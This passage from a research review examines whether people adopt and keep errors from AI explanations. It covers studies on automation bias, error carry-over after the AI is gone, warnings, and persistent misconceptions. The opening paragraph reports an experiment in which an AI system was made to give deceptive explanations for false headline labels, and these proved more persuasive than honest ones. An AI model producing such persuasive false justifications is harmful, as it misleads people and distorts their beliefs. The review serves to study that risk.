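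*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people made 11,780 judgements about news headlines. An AI system that wrongly labelled a headline true or false misled people more when it also gave a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. These results may not apply to innocent mistakes, because the researchers had the AI produce explanations that justified falsehoods. Participants did find logically invalid explanations less credible, so they noticed some flaws in the reasoning.

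Experiments outside medicine also found that explanations made people more compliant without making them more accurate. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* on a study in which 228 experienced evaluators screened entries to a contest for social projects. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a written rationale made the evaluators follow the AI more often, especially when it advised rejection, but did not improve their decisions further. A recommendation counted as wrong if an expert panel disagreed with it, which is a softer standard than a licensing exam's answer key. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

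The clearest evidence that explanations can help people catch errors comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 27.5% of the time if they saw only that answer and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an AI explanation. With the AI explanation, they also accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%). Explanations by human experts helped less on both counts.

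LSAT questions test reasoning about a short text, so readers can check each step of an explanation against that text. A student who asks what a p-value is has nothing to check the reply against. Premise 2 is therefore probably weakest for arguments that readers can check against a text, and strongest for definitions and facts they have to take on trust.

### Why fluency misleads

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a model of how a student should react to advice. Suppose the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs. It then recommends drug B in 73% of the cases where B is right and in 27%/4 = 6.75% of the cases where B is wrong, so it is about 10.8 times as likely to recommend B when B is right. A student with no idea of the answer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that B is right. If the AI recommends B, she should multiply these odds by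 10.8, which gives 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that B is right.

In the model, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds a second time, by a factor of

exp(λq),

where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly that impression sways the student. If the factor is 2, the odds become 5.4 to 1 and she ends up 84% sure. The extra confidence would be justified if good explanations came mainly with right answers. Khanna and colleagues assume that they do not, because a language model can write equally fluent reasons for whatever answer it has reached.

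The LSAT results suggest that this assumption is too strong for some tasks, but it fits what happened in Wuhan. The researchers used how far each student moved their points to estimate how accurate the student thought the AI was. Without explanations, students treated it as 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88% and 79%. Students trusted the advice more whether it was right or wrong, and became hardly any better at telling the difference.

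Trusting a person's fluent explanation is reasonable. Khanna and colleagues cite research on financial advice between peers, which found that explanations helped accurate information spread, largely because people gave richer explanations for correct answers. A rich explanation from a chatbot is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, and unlike textbooks, chatbots reply to a reader's own question in a friendly tone.

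Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested the effect of a chatbot's tone in an experiment at Penn State, described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The 477 participants believed they were trying out a health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Although the errors were far from subtle, participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

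The researchers also tried several ways of prompting people to check. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, which nearly half of those given the option did. Some who clicked may already have been suspicious, so the button may have had less effect than the result suggests.

People can also miss an error because the explanation is vague. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be because a vague explanation contains fewer claims that a reader could recognize as false. For example, "the border looks irregular" is true of many more moles than "the border is notched at the upper left."

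People also treat consistency as a sign of truth. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work finding that people who looked up information with AI were largely sensitive to whether its answers were consistent, and less sensitive to whether they were correct. AI models often make the same errors, so a student who checks one chatbot's wrong definition of a p-value with a second chatbot may get the same definition again. She will probably then be more confident in it than if she had not checked.

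### Whether experience protects

Physicians did much better than laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin diseases and asked them to name up to three possible diagnoses. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even if its explanation was convincing. Orson Xu, the lead author, says an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, whereas a beginner may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

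The physicians' steadiness is weak evidence that experience helps people resist wrong advice. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice had few correct diagnoses to overturn. The laypeople had an easier task with two possible answers and started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison. The students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience helps.

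Wrong advice can badly mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment shows only how well experience protects against wrong advice given without reasons.

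Training in the use of AI is another possible protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

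These averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If the planted errors did not affect results in those cases, the gap in leading diagnoses was about 29 points in the other three, where the physicians were right about 62% of the time. They therefore avoided many of the errors, but not necessarily by noticing them, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

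In Wuhan, knowing more gave students who doubted themselves little protection against a flawed AI explanation. Khanna and colleagues measured students' knowledge by how often their first choice was right, and their confidence by how sure they were of it. When the AI was wrong, students with above-average knowledge but below-average confidence gave the right drug 22.4% of their points if they saw only the recommendation, and 10.0% if they also saw an explanation. For students below average in both, the figures were 10.6% and 7.6%. The explanation therefore removed most of the advantage that knowledge had given. This analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, but the result makes sense, because a confident argument may talk students out of a right answer they only half remember.

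Physicians do notice some flaws when a model shows its reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected the reasoning of o3, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4o, in 50 cases because it was circular or contained made-up information. In 49 of those cases, they also declined to rank its final answer first. They were less successful with a reasoning model that did not use tools to verify its work. They trusted an incorrect output from that model in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. Experts can probably spot a circular argument more easily than a sound-looking argument for the wrong disease.

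If experience helps people notice flawed explanations, it matters how the next generation will gain it. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had practised for six years on average, so most of them had probably trained before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They could compare its explanations with what they had learned from other sources. A doctor who learned the subject from AI explanations may have only those to compare a new one with, and that comparison will not reveal an error the AI systems share.

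Columbia DBMI reports that even physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. A student who reads an explanation before attempting a problem is in the same position. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students in the early years of their course did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful influence. But the students gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, so future doctors who train with it might reach a given level of knowledge sooner and be better able to catch errors. Researchers could test this by repeating Xu and colleagues' trial in several years with physicians who trained with AI and have practised for as long as the original participants had.

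### Whether rare errors are harder to notice

As AI systems improve, readers will meet fewer errors and may become worse at noticing those that remain. Psychologists have found something similar in visual search, which they call the prevalence effect. People who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, for example, miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. Reading an explanation is a different task, but a reader who has seen a hundred good explanations in a row also has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

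Checking also finds errors less often. If 2% of explanations contain a subtle flaw, a reader who checks every one will find an error about once in 50 checks. At three minutes per check, finding each error takes about two and a half hours. Few people would keep that up, and it would be hard to call them careless for stopping. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check.

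Even so, fewer errors are usually better. Suppose that 20 explanations in 100 are wrong and readers accept 12 of the errors. If the AI improves until only two in 100 are wrong, readers can accept at most two, even if they stop noticing errors altogether. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it. Even if the pathologists had accepted all 120 wrong predictions, there would have been about four corrections for every error accepted.

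Rare errors matter more for drift than this arithmetic implies. Developers can fix the mistakes that users report, so the ones that remain are likely to be those that few people notice.

None of these trials varied how often the AI was wrong while keeping the errors themselves the same, and most used error rates far above the 2.3% in lung pathology.

| Study | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Source of the errors |
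|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | 50% in the group with errors | Planted in GPT-4o's advice |
| Mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 24% | Planted; the AI was simulated |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | 27% | GPT-4o's own |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 laypeople | 17% | An image classifier's own, explained by GPT-4V |
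| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists | 2.3% | The AI's own |

It would take a long experiment to test whether the rarity of flawed explanations affects how often people notice them. Researchers could give two groups the same flawed explanations, placing one after every four sound explanations for the first group and one after every 49 for the second. A participant in the second group would have to read 500 explanations to see ten flawed ones.

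### Planted errors and older models

Danry and colleagues, Teng and colleagues and the researchers in Pakistan deliberately used wrong explanations or advice. Because the groups differed only in the error, these trials show its effect clearly, but they don't measure how often people miss the errors that AI systems make on their own. Planted errors could be easier to spot than real ones if the researchers made them too crude, or harder if they chose them to be tempting. Participants who see an error in every second case may also become suspicious, and the trials would then understate how much people miss in everyday use.

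Khanna and colleagues and Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the AI's own errors. But an AI tends to fail on questions that people also find hard, so the students in Wuhan did poorly when GPT-4o was wrong partly because those cases were difficult. The comparison between students with and without explanations still holds, since both groups faced the same kind of questions.

The models are also old. GPT-4V and GPT-4o make more mistakes than current systems, so the trials cannot show how many wrong explanations people receive today. They are more informative about how people respond to a wrong explanation, though this could change too. Khanna and colleagues expect better models to write more persuasive explanations of wrong answers, which would make each error more harmful. Better models might also indicate when they are unsure. In Wuhan, some students saw the AI's top two choices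 with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and others saw only one recommendation. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug 18.2% of their points, compared with 10.4% for the others. Adding an explanation cut these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%, so persuasive explanations undid some of the benefit of showing uncertainty.

These trials also provide little evidence about right answers with wrong reasons, because most recorded only which answer people chose. A medical student who picks the right drug because of a false account of how it works counts as a success. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) came closer to testing this, using chest X-rays. People did worse when the AI's answer was right but its explanation contained many errors. Some evidently noticed the errors and rejected the correct answer because of them. An explanation with one false sentence and a correct conclusion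 would give them much less warning. To find out who believes the false sentence, researchers would have to ask participants to explain the answer in their own words.

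## Whether the error stays when the AI is gone

Premise 3 is that readers keep an AI's errors after they stop using it. But a student who believes a chatbot's false definition of a p-value on Monday may have forgotten it by Friday or read the correct one. Experiments show that people repeat an AI system's mistakes after they stop getting its help. However, most of these experiments ended within minutes, and the clearest ones used simple visual tasks and advice without reasons.

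### What counts as carry-over

To show that people keep an AI system's error after they stop using it, researchers have to test them without the AI and compare them with a control group that learned the subject without AI. Suppose 45% of students who learned about p-values from a chatbot choose the 3% reading on such a test, and so do 40% of the control group. The chatbot probably accounts for only about five percentage points, since students can get the same error from a lecturer. The wrong answers must also match the AI's, because a group that has practised less or lost interest will make other mistakes too.

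### An invented disease

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, designed an experiment that meets these conditions. Participants played doctors looking for Lindsay Syndrome, a disease the researchers had made up so that nobody would already have beliefs about it. Each picture of a tissue sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. (Half of the participants learned the opposite rule, with everything else reversed to match.)

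After a practice round that they had to pass, participants classified 60 samples. Half saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI system. The other half saw no labels. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The wrong labels were all "positive", as if the AI's threshold for the disease were too low.

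The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, ended there. Students who saw the labels misclassified about two of the ten samples on average, and the others fewer than one. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, also tested whether the error carried over. After the 60 samples, participants classified 25 more, and nobody saw labels. Five of these had the 40/60 mix that the AI had always got wrong.

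While the labels were on the screen, the assisted group misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples and the control group 6%. After the labels were gone, the assisted group misclassified 18% and the control group 5%. The gap shrank from 29 percentage points to 13, so a little under half of the AI's effect remained.

These mistakes matched the AI's. Samples with 60% dark cells are as close to an even mix as the ones the AI mislabelled, but the AI had labelled them correctly, and the assisted group got only 2% of them wrong in the unaided phase. People who had just stopped looking carefully would presumably have misjudged both kinds. The unaided phase also included five samples that were exactly half dark and half light, a mix the AI had never labelled. The assisted group classified these in the direction of the AI's error 58% of the time, compared with 43% in the control group. Some participants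 seem to have picked up a false rule and applied it to a new case.

Vicente and Matute also consider the less worrying possibility that people needed time to start examining the samples for themselves again. Their third experiment makes this less likely. It had 197 participants and a longer unaided phase, with ten of the critical samples. People who started with the AI misclassified 37% of these samples with its help and then 33% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who started without the AI got 7% wrong while working alone.

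About 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Evidently, people can know that an AI system makes mistakes without knowing which of their own judgements came from those mistakes.

People also varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, the spread of scores suggests that most of the assisted group returned to the correct rule, while a minority kept applying the AI's. The size of that minority matters more for drift than the average does.

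The effect also appeared when Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 86 medical students, described in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*. The results given here come from *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026), a review of several such studies. In the unaided phase, students who had used the biased AI misclassified 26% of the critical samples, compared with 1% for those who had not. They did slightly better on the other samples, with almost no errors compared with about 2%. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that the original analysis treated several answers from the same student as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, though the gap of 25 points is still large.

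In all of these experiments, the AI gave labels without reasons, so they show carry-over from advice but don't test carry-over from explanations. The disease was also unlike anything a student learns, and participants had no reason to remember the rule, which could make the error fade sooner than a false idea about p-values would. But no lecturer or textbook contradicted the AI, which could make the error last longer.

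### Warnings

If people repeat an AI system's errors because they trusted it too much, a warning beforehand might help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with the same invented disease. In their first experiment, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told a third group nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general warning, on a separate screen, that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people later misclassified the critical samples without AI.

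| Experiment | Participants | No warning | Warning about errors | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 19% | 7% | – |
| 2 | 198 | about 28% | about 14% | – |
| 3 | 243 | 24% | 15% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the students told that the AI was 80% correct fell between the other two groups, at 13%. That statement was equivalent to the warning, but it seems to have prompted less caution.

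The warned groups did better in all three experiments, but the third shows that the warning had a limited effect. While the AI was on, people who had read the warning misclassified 32% of the critical samples, compared with 35% for people who used the AI without a warning and 4% for people without AI. In the unaided phase, the warned group misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from either the unwarned group's 24% or the 6% among people who had never had AI. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in both comparisons.

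The warning also had no measurable effect on how people classified the half-and-half samples. In the third experiment, both groups that had used the AI classified these samples in its direction more often than the group that had not. A notice that fills the screen just before a 13-minute task is probably more effective than small print that people see every day. The warning icon in the Penn State chatbot experiment, for example, did not reduce trust.

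Chatbots could also state uncertainty within their answers. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a teaching chatbot that always sounded uncertain. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. If every answer sounds uncertain, people can't tell from the wording which ones to check, and they may become less willing to accept correct ones. Shorter replies helped learners notice logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more.

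Feedback might work better than a warning, because it tells people which answers were wrong. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente (2026) in which medical students made simulated diagnoses with AI advice. Some of the students learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. When they later worked without the AI, these students correctly classified 56% of the cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic sign, while students who had received only advice correctly classified 48%. But the right answer to every such case was "positive", and the students with feedback did worse on the other cases, so they may only have become more likely to answer "positive".

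### Errors in teaching and explanations

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions closer to the way students use AI. The researchers built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners could check its replies against an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it. Learners still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

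Learners who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made no errors. Few studies of AI errors report an effect this large. But learners could still use the chatbot during the practice session, so some of them may have applied what it had just told them without remembering it for long. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not fully control who was in which group, and it covered only a short period. It shows that errors in a chatbot's teaching can seriously hurt learners' performance at the time.

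The drop was larger for people who knew less about statistics beforehand. Tiffany Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students when they first learn a concept and bringing the chatbots in later in the course. The tissue-sample experiments give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. In the third experiment of 2023, people who had just classified 40 samples on their own with few mistakes misclassified 37% of the critical samples as soon as they started working with the AI. But they had known the rule for only a few minutes, and a student who has studied statistics for a term might hold on to what they learned better.

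A wrong reason for a right answer is the hardest flaw to notice. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn from such reasons. They asked 160 Americans to identify buildings in photographs as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six photographs alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4o's classification, one with no explanation, one with a correct explanation and one with a wrong explanation. A wrong explanation might be that a building was Georgian because of its strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which are typical of Art Deco.

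At the end, participants also described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness.

| Help received | Correct classifications afterwards, without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI classification only | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| With correct explanation | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| With wrong explanation | 63.3% | 54.6% |

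Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impair what people can do afterwards. Their evidence is the nine-point gap between the last two groups in the first column of figures, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085). Most of that gap existed before anyone received help, when the group later given correct explanations scored 58.8% and the group later given wrong ones scored 52.1%. The first group then improved by 13.7 points and the second by 11.2, a small difference for groups of 40 people. People given wrong explanations still classified more buildings correctly than people who had no AI, presumably because they learned from the correct classifications and ignored or forgot the explanations.

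The descriptions are better evidence for premise 3. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the classifications. The two groups classified buildings about equally well, so an ordinary test would have missed this difference. But the people who had read wrong explanations did not score significantly lower on their descriptions than people without AI, and the score measured only how correct the descriptions were. To show carry-over, someone would have to count how many descriptions attributed Art Deco features to Georgian houses.

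A study of mathematics teaching found no such harm. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for a set of twelve problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases, and the fourth received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who received no feedback.

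Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. They did take longer and report more confusion than learners without feedback, and learners rated feedback with more errors as less accurate. The explanation is plausible for mathematics, where a student can rework a calculation and see that the feedback is wrong. If it is right, the result is weak evidence about subtle flaws. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no statistically significant improvement. This may be because errors are harder to notice in feedback that is often right, but the study did not test that.

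### Learning a bias gradually

Carry-over may build up over many small encounters. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Earlier participants had chosen "more sad" slightly too often (53% of the time), and an AI system trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

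New participants then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer, seeing the AI's, and having the chance to change their minds. Before they worked with the AI, their answers had shown no overall bias. In the first block with the AI, their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time, and by the last block 61%. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they were not copying it. The experiment shows that people absorb a bias, but because the AI was still taking part, we can't tell whether they keep it.

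This is one of the few experiments that compare AI with a human source. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased to begin with. Glickman and Sharot also tested the effect of mislabelling the source. When they presented human answers as an AI's, the share of "more sad" judgements rose from 49% to about 55%. When they presented the AI's answers as a person's, it rose from about 51% to 55%, a smaller increase than when people knew the answers came from an AI. People may therefore pick up more of the same error if they think it comes from a machine, at least on a task where they expect machines to do well.

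In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested whether AI-generated pictures affected people's choices after the pictures were gone. They asked 100 participants which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after showing them pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which were of White men. Participants chose a White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%. The change was modest, but participants saw the pictures only briefly, and the pictures contained no argument.

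People also learn from an accurate AI. In a task about the direction of moving dots, participants' own estimates were off by an average of 15.0 points before they worked with an accurate algorithm and 13.5 points while they worked with it. An AI that is usually right could therefore improve people's judgement overall and still pass on the one error it makes consistently, as happened with the medical students.

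### Lost skill

Doing worse without AI can also be a sign of lost skill. Suppose a doctor spends a year using software that points out growths in the bowel, then misses more of them when it is switched off. If she misses all kinds of growths, she is probably out of practice. But if she consistently dismisses flat growths as harmless because the software never marked any, she has learned an error from it.

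Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, found that doctors who had become used to AI during colonoscopies detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, less often when they worked without it. The study was observational, so another change at the same time may explain the result. Even if AI was the cause, a lower detection rate suggests that the doctors lost skill or attention and doesn't show that they held false beliefs about adenomas.

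Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in secondary-school mathematics classes. Some classes had no AI, some had a chatbot based on GPT, and some had a version designed as a tutor. All then took an exam without AI. Both chatbots greatly improved the students' practice work. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found weaker evidence of harm when they reanalysed the data with methods better suited to the small number of classes (44). The exam marks also do not show whether the students' wrong answers matched the chatbot's.

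*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gives a clearer case of lost effort. After solving twelve fraction problems with AI, participants got fewer problems right without it than a control group did. They also skipped more problems, about one in five, but skipping a problem does not show a misconception. The study may exaggerate the harm, because it excluded people who could not do basic fractions, and weaker participants in the AI group could have used the AI to pass that check.

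Losing a skill could still make the error more likely to persist after the AI is gone. An analyst who no longer works out p-values herself has fewer chances to discover that the chatbot's definition of them makes no sense.

### From minutes to years

The worry is about beliefs that last for years. The table shows how soon the researchers tested people.

| Study | What people got from the AI | When they took the test |
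|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023 | Wrong labels for one kind of sample | Later in the same session |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | Wrong labels for one kind of sample | In the next phase of the experiment |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026 | Wrong labels for one kind of sample | Later in a session of about 13 minutes |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | False statements about statistics | During the learning session |
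| Spitzer and colleagues, 2024 | Wrong reasons for right answers | Later in a session of about 15 minutes |
| Steinbach and colleagues, 2025 | Wrong feedback in mathematics | After each lesson |
| Glickman and Sharot, 2024: faces | Biased judgements | Throughout, with the AI still taking part |
| Glickman and Sharot, 2024: pictures | Unrepresentative pictures | Straight after seeing them |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2025 | Help with mathematics problems | Minutes after practice |
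| Corbett and Tangen, 2026 | Corrections of misconceptions | Immediately, after 10 days and after two months |

A test after fifteen minutes doesn't show how many people will still have an error a year later. If half of those who still had it lost it each month, about one in 4,000 would have it after a year (1/2¹² = 1/4,096). If half lost it in the first week and the rest kept it for good, half would still have it. Glickman and Sharot say that nobody knows how long the bias they measured lasts.

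Corbett and Tangen followed people for much longer than the others, but they studied whether AI can correct false beliefs rather than cause them. They recruited 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology. Some talked with an AI system that argued against their misconception, some read a textbook-style refutation, and others talked with the AI about a neutral topic. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that the corrective conversation reduced belief more than the textbook passage did at first, and that both groups still believed the misconception less than the neutral group two months later.

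So a single conversation with AI can change what people believe for at least two months, even though misconceptions tend to resist correction. False statements can probably have such an effect too. But this conversation aimed to change one belief, whereas a subtle flaw is usually a sentence in an explanation of something else, and readers may forget it along with the rest. The result also counts in AI's favour, because it shows that corrections from AI can last.

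Outside the laboratory, people usually keep using the AI. A psychology student who asks about p-values every term may get the same false sentence each time, so she could forget it between terms and still believe it at every exam. Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased with each block of faces, which suggests that repetition matters. A study that removes the AI after one session and tests people a year later would miss the effect of repeated exposure, so it would probably underestimate how many regular users believe the error at any given time.

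## Why misconceptions last in a person's mind

Premise 4 is that people and institutions correct errors slowly. Experiments with AI provide little evidence about how quickly individuals do so, because the longest followed people for only two months. But psychologists studied persistent false beliefs long before chatbots existed, and they have tested people in their sixties on science they learned at school. Most of this research concerns errors people pick up from everyday life, which may be harder to correct than errors from an AI explanation.

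### Old theories survive beside new ones

Children form theories about the world before anyone teaches them science. They conclude that the sun circles the Earth because it appears to cross the sky, and that plants are not alive because, unlike animals, they do not seem to move. Psychologists call these *intuitive theories*. These theories can persist even after students learn the scientific account.

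Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether misconceptions last. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. For half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", the intuitive answer matches the scientific one. For the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", the two answers conflict.

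The students judged about 84% of the intuitive statements correctly and 63% of the counterintuitive ones. They also took longer over the counterintuitive statements, averaging 3.8 seconds compared with 3.3, and in nine of the ten subjects they were significantly slower even when the researchers counted only correct answers. Their speed is better evidence that the old theory persists than their accuracy, because some students could have made more mistakes only because they had never learned the science. Students who had discarded the old theory should have had no reason to hesitate. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) reports that a fuller study by Shtulman and Valcarcel, published in 2012, found this conflict between intuition and science for 86% of 50 concepts.

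Shtulman and Harrington gave the same test to 104 students and to 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The two groups were about equally accurate, but counterintuitive statements delayed the older adults by 0.69 seconds and the students by 0.36. Older people answer everything more slowly, which explains part of the difference. Questions about fractions account for much of the rest, and in six of the ten subject areas the age groups did not differ significantly. The delay had evidently not disappeared after some forty more years of life. The older group included ten science professors, who made fewer mistakes than the others but also hesitated.

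Even specialists show the effect in their own field. Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, tested 25 physicists in a brain scanner. On physics statements, the physicists were right 96.3% of the time when intuition agreed with science. When the two conflicted, they were right 80.6% of the time and took 0.64 seconds longer to answer. The conflicting statements also produced more activity in frontal brain regions that researchers associate with suppressing a response.

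Some of these delays may have a simpler explanation. "Coral is alive" might take longer to judge than "Fish are alive" because coral is a less familiar example, and any hard question might produce more activity in the frontal regions. But unfamiliarity does not easily explain why adults hesitate over the Earth's orbit around the sun, which they have all heard about many times.

A physicist who needs an extra half-second to give the right answer does not hold the misconception in any sense that matters for long-term drift in beliefs. These studies suggest that correction is less secure than an ordinary exam would indicate and that the old idea can return, but they do not show that correction fails. Shtulman and Young report in *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?* that people with Alzheimer's disease often judge fire and wind to be alive, even with no time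 limit, while healthy people of the same age do not. The coexistence of old and new ideas might also protect people from AI errors. If new learning does not erase old ideas, a student who has understood a topic and then reads a flawed explanation may keep the correct idea as well.

### Corrections that people remember but do not use

A person can accept a correction and still reason from the error. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, and their standard experiment is about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short messages. Early on they read that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet was empty. Most can recall the correction afterwards, but when asked what might explain the intensity of the fire or the thick smoke, many still mention the paint or the gas.

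In a well-known version of the experiment published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found that people relied on the error less if the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. Without another cause, a reader who stops believing that the paint caused the fire has no explanation for it.

A correction about p-values leaves a similar gap. A student who learns that a p-value of 0.03 is not the probability that chance produced a result will still want to know that probability, and the correct definition does not provide it. In an exam that covers only the definition, she may answer correctly and appear to have dropped the misconception, then write in her dissertation that chance is an unlikely explanation because p was only 0.03.

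### Why people do not look for corrections

People look for a correction only if they suspect they need one, and they tend to overrate how well they understand the way things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then explained in writing, step by step, how four of the items work, answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items.

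People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be partly because people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone with a wrong idea of how a vaccine works may feel that she understands vaccines perfectly well and so see no reason to ask, whereas someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia usually knows that she has.

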